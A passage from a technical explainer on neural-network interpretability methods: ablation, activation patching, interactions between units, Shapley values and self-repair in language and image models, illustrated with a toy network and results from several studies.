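Chance is 50%, so ablating the right unit removed the network's ability to handle the difficult sentences. The mixed sentences would have hidden the singular unit's role, just as overall accuracy hid the bed unit's.

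These units' activations are consistent with their effects. Each unit stores the number of either singular or plural subjects and keeps it until the verb, regardless of the noun in between. Their outgoing weights also have opposite signs for singular and plural verbs. The singular unit's stored value is negative for singular subjects, so its negative weights to singular verbs make those verbs more probable.

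Lakretz and colleagues could also predict the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words after the subject, but these other units followed the most recent noun, so they indicate the right number for "the boy greets" and the wrong one for "the boy near the cars". Reading the number from a unit's activation therefore did not show which sentences depended on that unit.

The two-unit mechanism also explains an error that *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes. When one long-distance agreement is nested inside another, the network has more trouble with the inner one. The number units are already storing the outer subject's number, so for the inner verb the network has to rely on the units that track the most recent noun.

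*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests selectivity in language models by mean-ablating neurons that respond to one of a word's two meanings. In models with up to 345 million parameters, this changed the output probabilities three to five times as much as ablating matched neurons that did not distinguish the meanings. The ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1 in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters. In GPT-2, ablating neurons for one meaning raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other.

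### Effects outside the strongest activations

Descriptions of units usually come from the few inputs that activate them most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect those inputs account for. They zeroed each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and calculated its impact on each of 50,000 ImageNet test images. The impact is the average of two changes, one in accuracy and one in loss, each as a share of the network's total. They then computed

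top impact(β) = sum of |impact| over the most activating fraction β of images ÷ sum of |impact| over all images

If every image mattered equally, the top impact would equal β. The averages over all channels were:

| Most activating images | Share of the total impact |
|---|---|
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% |

Each of the top 100 images has about 7.6 times the average impact, but there are so few of them that they contribute only 1.5% of the total. The share from the top 10% of images rises from 12.4% in the first layer to 39.4% in the last group of layers, so strong activations are a better guide to what a unit controls late in the network. The formula uses absolute values, so harmful effects count as much as helpful ones. A large share for weaker activations could therefore come from many small effects with no common purpose.

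Some channels have a second recognisable subject that activates them less strongly. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing but also, more weakly, to dogs and similar animals, which someone who looked only at its top images would miss.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. To test a description, they use it to predict the unit's activation on new images, write the predictions into the network, and compute

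score = 1 − (change in loss with predicted activations ÷ change in loss with the mean activation)

A perfect description scores 1, and one that is no better than the mean scores 0. The best method averaged 0.073 in the last group of layers, compared with about 0.02 for earlier methods. Even these fuller descriptions left out most of the information in a unit's activation that the network used.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

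In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is the input it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on the output. The unit's contribution depends on both.

The CODEC method uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each channel contributes to the logit of the network's top answer. In ResNet-50, contributions were sparser than activations, meaning fewer channels accounted for most of the total on a given image. A contribution can also be negative when the activation is positive. For example, a channel can fire strongly and lower the answer's logit.

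A sparse autoencoder then finds "modes", groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For each class, Melander and colleagues took the mode most correlated with it and ablated the channels with the largest weights in that mode. Ablating these channels eliminated recognition of the target class with fewer ablations than when the modes came from an autoencoder trained on activations. For black widow spiders, ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

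The difference was larger in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. In the later layers of its residual stream, ablating the channels from activation modes hurt other classes more than the target class, so a group of channels can evidently be active for a class without supporting it. The difference was smaller for MLP units, partly because removing a whole MLP block's output lowered performance by only about 10%, but contribution modes still did better in the later layers.

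Contributions have an advantage here because their calculation starts from the network's chosen answer, so it includes information about the class that activations lack. The results still fit the earlier comparison by Dhamdhere and colleagues, in which activation alone barely predicted the effect of ablating a filter.

### Causal and correlational rankings

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues directly compared the two ways of choosing a unit in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026). They gave five language models a record with a website's domain name and IP address (its numerical address on the internet) and asked for one of the two. They used ablations to find between one and nine attention heads per model that mattered for the task, then ranked the individual "neurons" in those heads. A neuron in this study is one entry of a head's output, not an MLP unit.

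The causal ranking used the fall in the log probability of the correct answer's first token after zeroing the neuron. The correlational ranking used information gain:

information gain = H(Y) − Σ P(bin) × H(Y given bin)

Here Y is whether the prompt asks for network information or is an ordinary arithmetic question, and H measures uncertainty. The researchers sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins and calculated how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about Y, which requires no intervention.

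They also built a detector for network questions from the top neuron in the causal ranking. The table gives its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The new data came from a different set of internet records and from trivia questions.

| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUC on the original kind of data | AUC on new data |
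|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one model. In Qwen3-8B, only one head had passed the earlier tests, so the top neuron in both rankings had to come from that head. A disagreement over first place could also reflect a small difference between similar neurons, and Kadir and colleagues suggest that several neurons may carry overlapping signals. Comparing the full rankings would be more informative.

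A separate problem is that a description of what activates a unit can be accurate on one set of inputs and fail on another. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rankings agreed and the detector had been perfect, but judging by the AUC, the neuron's activation was almost useless for recognising network questions from the new source.

Causal rankings can be unreliable too, if the effects are too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports how ablations in a reasoning model with 250,880 MLP neurons changed the average loss on the model's written reasoning. Ablating a single neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, while a sham change the size of a rounding error changed it by 0.0001. A ranking of such effects would be mostly noise. The margin on a few relevant prompts may still show a clear effect, as it did for individual units in other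 models.

### Describing both sides of a unit

These results support describing a unit by both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a learned feature that responds to sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

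They compared ways of automatically writing such descriptions for learned features in three models and for 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One method used the texts that activated the unit most. Another clamped the unit at a high value and listed the tokens whose logits changed most. A third multiplied the unit's output vector by the model's output weights to find the tokens it promotes directly, which doesn't require running the model.

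In the input test, a language model used the description to write sentences that should or should not activate the unit. In the output test, a second language model read the description and tried to identify which of three texts was written with that unit amplified. The other two were written with other units amplified. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both.

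The distinction matters when steering a model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a learned feature that fires on words like "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school" instead of writing sensibly about the concept. Features with a clear effect on the output steered the model better, but they rarely also had a clear input pattern.

A report on a unit can keep the two parts separate, as in this example for the plural unit in Lakretz and colleagues' network:

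| Part | What to report | The plural unit |
|---|---|---|
| What drives it | The inputs that activate it, weakly as well as strongly, and the data used to find them | Plural subjects, with the value kept until the verb |
| What it drives | The intervention, the output measure and the effect on each kind of input | Plural verbs; zeroing the unit lowers accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% on "the boys near the car", with little change for singular subjects |

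The experimenter should choose some of the inputs for the second part without regard to how strongly they activate the unit, since its strongest activations may account for only a small share of its effect. If ablation has no visible effect, the experimenter should report the smallest effect the experiment could have detected. If the experimenter has studied only what activates the unit, the unit's name should describe only that, such as "fires on beds".

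## Units that share or combine their effects

Ablating one unit shows what the network loses while every other unit still works. If a second unit supplies the same signal, ablating just one can have no effect even though the network relies on the pair. If two units work only together, ablating either one removes their whole joint contribution, so testing each unit alone counts that contribution twice. Telling these cases apart requires changing two or more units in the same run.

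### Redundancy and cooperation

On the clean input of the example network, ablating a1 alone leaves the margin at 2 because r offsets the change, and the same is true for a2. Setting both gains to 0 gives a margin of 0 + 0 − 0 + 3 − 3 = 0. The two single ablations cost nothing, but the joint ablation costs 2. The difference is the pairwise interaction:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating the first − effect of ablating the second

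For a1 and a2, this is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2.

Two units are redundant if either is enough to maintain the output, and they cooperate if the network needs both. For an example of cooperation, suppose the margin were r + c − 3, so that a1 and a2 could reach it only through r. The clean margin would still be 2, but ablating either unit would turn r off and cost 2. Ablating both would also cost 2, so the interaction would be 2 − 2 − 2 = −2. If each unit instead fed the margin separately with a weight of ½, their effects would simply add up:

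| Margin | Effect of ablating a1 | Effect of ablating a2 | Effect of ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 + a2 − r + c − 3 (redundant) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ½a1 + ½a2 + c − 3 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| r + c − 3 (cooperating) | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Ablating one unit at a time fails to detect either of the redundant units. It also overstates the combined effect of the cooperating units, because their separate effects add up to 4 when the most that can be lost is 2.

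The interaction depends on the gains. With nonnegative gains g₁ and g₂, the example network's margin is the smaller of 2g₁ + 2g₂ and 2. Halving both signals therefore leaves the margin at 2, and it falls below 2 only when the gains add up to less than 1.

Whether two units appear to interact also depends on the output measure. An experimenter who counts changed answers can mistake independent units for redundant or cooperating ones. Suppose two units each add 3 to the top answer's margin over the runner-up, independently. If the margin before ablation is 5, ablating one unit leaves 2 and ablating both leaves −1. The top answer changes only when both are gone, so the units look redundant. If the margin before ablation is 2, ablating either unit changes the top answer, so they look cooperative.

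Groups of three or more units can also have interactions that their single and pairwise effects don't account for. Ablating r alone raises the margin to 4, an effect of −2, and ablating r together with a1 leaves the margin at 2, an effect of 0. The interaction between a1 and r is therefore 0 − 0 − (−2) = 2, and so is the interaction between a2 and r. For a1, a2 and r together, the three single effects add up to −2 and the three pairwise interactions add up to 6, which predicts a joint effect of 4. The actual effect of ablating all three is 2, so the three-way interaction is 2 − 4 = −2.

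### The interaction inside a single patch

An interaction also affects experiments that change only one unit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that noising and denoising measure different quantities:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

Here the noising effect is the fall in the clean margin, and the denoising effect is the rise in the contrast margin. The interaction measures how much the unit's effect depends on what the rest of the network receives. For a1, the calculation takes four runs:

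| | Everything else from the contrast input | Everything else from the clean input |
|---|---|---|
| a1 = 0 | margin 0 | margin 2 |
| a1 = 2 | margin 2 | margin 2 |

In the right-hand column, changing a1 leaves the margin at 2, so the noising effect is 2 − 2 = 0. In the left-hand column, changing a1 raises the margin from 0 to 2, so the denoising effect is 2. The interaction is 0 − 2 = −2.

The interaction in the patching formula has the same size as the pairwise interaction between a1 and a2 but the opposite sign. Both come from the same four margins because the contrast input happens to set a1 and a2 to zero, just as ablation does. a1 has a larger effect when a2 is absent than when it is present, which makes the pairwise interaction positive and the patching interaction negative. Readers comparing papers need to check which definition each one uses.

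The same runs also account for the whole difference in contrast margin between the two inputs. Switching a1 alone to its clean value raises the margin by 2, and so does switching everything except a1. These effects add up to 4, and adding the interaction of −2 gives the actual difference of 2.

### Distance and curvature

The size of the interaction depends on how much the patch changes the unit, how much everything that bypasses the unit differs between the two inputs, and how curved the later calculation is between those values. In the simplest case, the margin is a product p × q, where p is the unit's activation and q stands for the rest of the network. If p = 3 and q = 5 on the clean input, and p = 1 and q = 2 on the contrast input, the noising effect is 15 − 5 = 10 and the denoising effect is 6 − 2 = 4. The interaction is the difference, 6, which equals the change in p times the change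 in q (2 × 3).

If p were 2 on the contrast input instead of 1, all three numbers would halve, to 5, 2 and 3. The interaction would be smaller, but the same size relative to the effects. Single units usually add little to the residual stream, so their interactions are likely to be small in absolute terms, but noising and denoising can still give different rankings of which units matter most. Moving q closer to its clean value brings the two effects closer together. With q = 4 on the contrast input, they are 10 and 8.

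The interaction vanishes if the later network is affine over the relevant range, meaning its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit's contribution then doesn't depend on the other units. The example network is affine as long as r stays on. If the contrast input had a1 = a2 = 1.5, the sum a1 + a2 would be at least 3 in all four runs, so r would stay on and both effects would be 0. The two methods would then agree, but neither would show that a1 can affect the margin. Similar prompts reduce the interaction partly because they test smaller changes in activation.

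*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compares the two rankings for all the attention heads in several language models. The correlations below range from almost perfect agreement to almost none:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation between noising and denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Choosing the right name, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
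| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Choosing the right name, with no name repeated in the contrast prompt | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| The same | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the name task that Li and Janson used, the right answer is the name that appears only once. One of the GPT-2 Small heads that copy this name to the output has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575. Its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294, which ranks 12th. Nine other heads help the model detect that a name is repeated. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by denoising, because restoring a single head achieves little in a prompt that has no repeated name. Noising therefore tends to rank redundant components too low, while denoising tends to do this to components that need partners.

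A single patch can show that a component interacts with the rest of the network, but not with which part. In GPT-2 Small, four other heads behave like the main name-copying heads and have negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate the main heads' work. But ablating the main heads changed the effect of three of the four by at most 0.02. Only joint interventions could rule out the main heads as the source of those three heads' negative interactions.

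Patching a set of units can also have a smaller effect than patching only some of them. Patching all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, while patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task lowered it by 4.75. Patching the other 118 heads alone lowered it by 1.44, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The other heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is patched.

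Benchmarks made from small artificial transformers rarely show such effects. Tracr compiles ordinary programs into transformer weights, and researchers test interpretability methods on these transformers because they already know the right answer. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs that *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examines, the interactions were practically zero for every component. A method that does well on these programs may therefore do worse on a trained model.

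### The "Lion King" group

Researchers often have to change many units to alter a trained language model's answer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that they usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Larger models also use more neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many MLP neurons a model has to keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

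Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in modern language models are understandable on their own. It also includes an example of intervening on a group of neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands with "Scar". Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves "Scar" with a probability of 0.91.

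The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters. Yavuz points out that it doesn't show whether four of the 18 would have been enough, whether a completely different set would have done the same, or whether the neurons act separately or only in combination. The public account also doesn't explain how the group's size was chosen. Yavuz tried to answer these questions for other groups in smaller models by testing every possible subset.

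### Every subset of twelve neurons

The experiment used 20 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" A model has to identify France, the "bridge", and then its capital, Paris. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B answered nearly all the single steps correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge instead. Yavuz kept the questions that a model answered correctly both in steps and as a whole, with a margin of at least 1 between the answer and the bridge.

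Yavuz chose twelve MLP neurons for each question much as in the first study, but based the choice on the effects of patching. Yavuz measured these effects only for the 300 neurons with the highest gradient-based estimates. Each patch came from the first step of the same question. For *The Lion King*, the model answered "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and its activations at the last token replaced those at the last token of the full question, whose correct answer is Scar.

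Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, so measuring them all was practical. A subset "flips" the answer if patching it lowers the margin below zero.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
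| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Pairs with a strong interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

The full group was rarely needed. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. The effect grew gradually as the number of neurons increased. The patches raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and also lowered the right answer's by a median of 3.7.

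In 17 of the 28 questions that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Whether to call such subsets redundant or cooperating depends on which answer the claim is about. Patching either one is enough to produce "Simba", so they are redundant for that answer, but they cooperate in keeping "Scar", which is lost unless both are left unpatched.

Separate subsets were also more common when the model was unsure, existing for 13 of the 15 questions with a clean margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz treats this as exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results. Some such pattern would follow from arithmetic alone, even if the neurons behaved identically at every margin. For example, if 12 neurons each lower the margin by 1 and the clean margin is 5.5, any six of them flip the answer, so the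 other six form a second flipping subset. If the clean margin is 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must overlap.

No more than 2% of pairs in any model interacted strongly. An interaction counted as strong only if it exceeded both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the measured rounding noise, which was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits depending on the model. The test could therefore miss an interaction of more than a logit where the noise was greatest. Small interactions can also add up. For example, 66 interactions of −0.03 would lower a group's joint effect by about 2. On average, a subset's effect was about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects, so adding up single-neuron results would have overstated the effects of most groups.

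The effect was specific to the question. When the question was rephrased, the subsets ranked in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. When Yavuz applied a group to a different question, patching from that question's own first step, the median drop in the margin was only 9% to 18% of its clean value, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% on the question the group came from.

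But inserting the bridge explains only part of the patches' effect. Activations from a different two-step question lowered the margin by 85% to 92%, even though they carried the wrong bridge or none, so much of the effect came from disrupting the right answer. The twelve neurons in the first study, by contrast, kept working normally when given activations from other questions.

The main limitation is the choice of candidates. A subset is minimal only relative to the 12 neurons in the group, and neurons outside it might have formed smaller sets. Choosing neurons by their individual effects also tends to exclude those that matter only in combination. It would exclude a1 and a2 in the example network, because each has a measured effect and a gradient-based estimate of zero. The study was also small, with one random control group per question and models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz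 did not check by generation that the separate subsets produce the bridge.

### Shapley values

With more than about 20 units, a full table of subsets is too large to measure or read. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, is a common way to reduce the table to one number per unit. The rule adds units to the network one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the output. Because that change depends on which units are already present, the rule averages it over every possible order.

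Let V(S) be the margin when only the units in S keep their signals, with n units in all. The value of unit i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × sum over every S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] ÷ (number of sets of the same size as S without i)

In the example network, with r and c working normally, a1 and a2 can be added in only two orders. Whichever unit is added first raises the margin from 0 to 2, and the second adds nothing. Each unit is first in one of the two orders, so each has a value of (2 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1. The values add up to 2, which is the total loss in margin from ablating both units.

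*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) lists the properties that make this division attractive. A unit that never changes the output gets zero, and interchangeable units get equal values. If a performance measure is the sum of two others, a unit's value on it is the sum of its values on those two. The Shapley formula is the only way to divide the total that has all these properties.

The idea came to neural networks from neuroscience. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. The method calculates each element's contribution from experiments that damage several elements at once. A companion paper, *Causal localization of neural function*, motivates this by pointing out that most lesion studies damage one site at a time and so reveal little about elements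 that interact.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) applied the method to a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves. Silencing the unit labelled neuron 0 hardly affected the score, but that unit had the highest Shapley value of any unit, as estimated from 1,000 random orders. Cutting only the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Evidently, removing the unit's feedback harmed the network more than silencing the unit entirely, perhaps because the altered unit kept sending misleading signals.

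They also found a few pairs of units in which damaging the second restored some of the performance lost by damaging the first. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect. Damaging only the first unit would make it look indispensable, even though the harm depends on the second unit being active.

### The cost of large networks

Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for all 17,216 convolutional filters in the image classifier Inception-v3. Exact values would require 2^17,216 subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou combined three shortcuts:

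- They averaged over a random sample of orders instead of all of them.
- They removed filters one by one from the full network and stopped measuring once its performance had collapsed, since further removals would make almost no difference.
- They kept sampling only those filters that might or might not belong among the top 100, and ignored those whose position was already clear.

The second and third shortcuts each cut the number of samples needed by roughly a factor of ten. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter, and the third shortcut reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters. That is still far more than the one run per input that an ordinary ablation needs.

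The network's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the ten filters with the highest Shapley values, by fixing them at their mean outputs, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. In tests on individual classes, removing a group of filters with high Shapley values also did more damage than removing a group chosen by their separate ablation effects. For carousels, accuracy was 8% after removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value and 40% after removing the top 20 by conductance, the gradient method of Dhamdhere and colleagues.

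Training affects how evenly units contribute to a network's performance. In a face classifier, training with dropout brought the Shapley values closer to zero and made the network more robust to removing filters, presumably because dropout encourages redundancy. Removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extended the multi-lesion approach to outputs with thousands of parts, such as the pixels of a generated image.

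### What the average hides

A Shapley value doesn't distinguish redundancy from cooperation. In the redundant version of the example network, the first unit to join adds 2 and the second adds 0. In the cooperating version, the first adds 0 and the second adds 2. In the independent version, each adds 1. Both a1 and a2 have a value of 1 in all three versions, but ablating a1 alone lowers the total by 0 in the redundant version, 2 in the cooperating version and 1 in the independent version. A high value isn't enough to predict the effect of removing a unit, as neuron 0 in the game-playing network also shows.

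A unit's positive and negative contributions can cancel. Ghorbani and Zou mention a pair of units that help only when both are present or both are absent. Suppose the margin is 2 in those two cases and 0 when just one unit is present. The first unit to join lowers the margin by 2 and the second raises it by 2, so each unit's value, averaged over both orders, is zero, even though ablating either one in the working network would lower the margin by 2.

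Shapley values also depend on which units are on the list. If r is added to the list in the example network, a1 and a2 get 4/3 each and r gets −2/3. The total is still 2, but a1 gets more credit than before because in some orders it joins before r, when r can't yet offset its effect. An experimenter who reports Shapley values should therefore also report which units were on the list, what replaced the missing ones, and the pairwise interactions.

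### Testing pairs, then subsets

A practical test starts with a short list of perhaps a dozen units. Most can reasonably be chosen using ablation effects and gradient estimates, but the list should also include some units that look important by another measure. In the example network, a1 has a total effect of zero, but either its direct effect of 2 or its denoising effect of 2 would put it on the list. Units that feed the same later unit, or have similar output vectors, are also good candidates for redundancy.

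The next step is to test all the pairs:

```
function pair_interactions(x, units):
    clean = run(x)
    for each unit i in units:
        effect[i] = clean.margin - run(x, write = { i: 0 }).margin
    for each pair i, j in units:
        both = run(x, write = { i: 0, j: 0 })
        interaction[i, j] = clean.margin - both.margin - effect[i] - effect[j]
    return effect, interaction
```

Testing 12 units this way takes one clean run, 12 single ablations and 66 joint ones, or 79 runs per prompt. Because 1,000 units would form 499,500 pairs, the experimenter makes a short list first. Means or patched values can replace the zeros, as long as the single and joint runs use the same ones. To find out which interactions are too small to trust, the experimenter can repeat some runs with a different batch size, as Yavuz did, and measure the interactions among random pairs of units from the same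 layers.

The single effects and pairwise interactions together predict the effect of ablating the whole list. If the prediction is wrong, as it is for a1, a2 and r, some interaction among three or more units must matter. The prediction can also be correct because such interactions cancel out, so with a dozen units it is still worth running all 4,096 subsets. Twenty units have about a million subsets, so it makes more sense to shorten the list or sample subsets.

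The table of subsets shows the smallest set whose ablation changes the answer, whether a separate set does the same, and whether any unit belongs to every such set. The experimenter should report these results with the clean margin, because small sets and separate sets are more likely to change the answer when the margin is small, and then test the same subsets on new prompts. If two units interact strongly, the claim should be about the pair. In the example network, the results support the claim that the first answer's lead on the clean input depends on having at least one of a1 and a2.

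## Compensation by later layers

In the example network, ablating a1 alone leaves the margin unchanged because r offsets a1's direct effect. At a gain of g, a1 directly adds 2g to the margin and r subtracts 2g, so ablating a1 (g = 0) removes both contributions.

Researchers call this self-repair: a component has a large direct effect, but ablating it barely moves the output because later components change. Its size is

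self-repair = direct effect − total effect

For a1, this is 2 − 0 = 2. r follows the same formula at every gain, including the normal gain of 1, even though the term suggests a response to damage. Researchers disagree about how far self-repair in language models works the same way.

### Erasers and backups

McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that would hide an ablation completely. An eraser subtracts whatever an earlier component adds. A backup does nothing until the earlier component's signal is missing, then supplies it. Suppose that a unit contributes 2g to the margin and that its backup starts to act when the gain falls below 0.5:

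| Gain | Unit's own contribution | Eraser's contribution | Sum with the eraser | Backup's contribution | Sum with the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Deleting the unit has a total effect of zero in both cases, so deletion can't distinguish the eraser from the backup. Intermediate gains can, because the eraser's contribution changes as soon as the gain drops below 1, while the backup's contribution stays at zero for the first half of the range.

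### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found signs of both mechanisms in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with that layer's output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each prompt. They measured the logit of the model's original top answer and calculated each later layer's direct effect on it before and after the ablation to see which layers compensated.

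In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also compensated by lowering it less when the ablated attention layer no longer supported that answer, much as r does.

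Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1 would have a total effect of about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation, and nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers.

Earlier researchers had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout was the cause. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for the effect. They didn't establish another cause. They studied only one model and one kind of prompt, and because they studied whole layers, their results don't show which units inside a layer compensate.

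### Noise, normalisation and erasing neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads by resampling, using ordinary text and several model families. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

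They found some self-repair even for heads with no later attention or MLP layer to compensate for them. The cause was the final normalisation. A head that supports the right answer often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so ablating it shortens the stream. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that is left. Let q be the clean denominator divided by the denominator after the ablation. If nothing else changes, then

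total effect = q × direct effect − (q − 1) × clean logit

With a direct effect of 0.5, a clean logit of 10 and q = 1.02, the total effect is 0.51 − 0.20 = 0.31. The 2% change in the denominator makes the total effect more than a third smaller than the direct effect, even though no later unit has changed.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. The effect also varies with the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation denominator shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing.

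They also traced part of the erasure in MLP layers to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a neuron that depends on it adds −0.7x. Ablating the component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and self-repair is 0.7x. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. Which neuron compensated most varied between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last layer changed at least a little, and many of these changes cancelled out, so the few largest changes don't fully explain the self-repair.

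Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They tentatively suggest that some of it arises because several heads can do the same job. If an early head does the job, later ones don't repeat it, but if someone ablates the early head, the later ones still receive the information that triggers the job, so they can do it instead. In support, they report that GPT-2 Small's backup heads also copy names on some ordinary text, without any ablation. They also note that some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against the idea.

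### A signed dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of what earlier studies saw has one explanation. In their account, later units already oppose a unit before it is ablated, and the ablation only removes the signal they were opposing.

To test this, they asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. The margin was the average logit of words for the right verdict minus that of words for the wrong one.

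They changed the activation of a "core" neuron, one that supports the right verdict, along a scale set by the two statements in each pair. The midpoint is the average of the neuron's clean activations on the two. At dose λ, its activation is

midpoint + λ × (clean activation − midpoint)

For a neuron with an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 3:

| Dose | Meaning | Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false statement |
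|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | clean | 5 | 1 |
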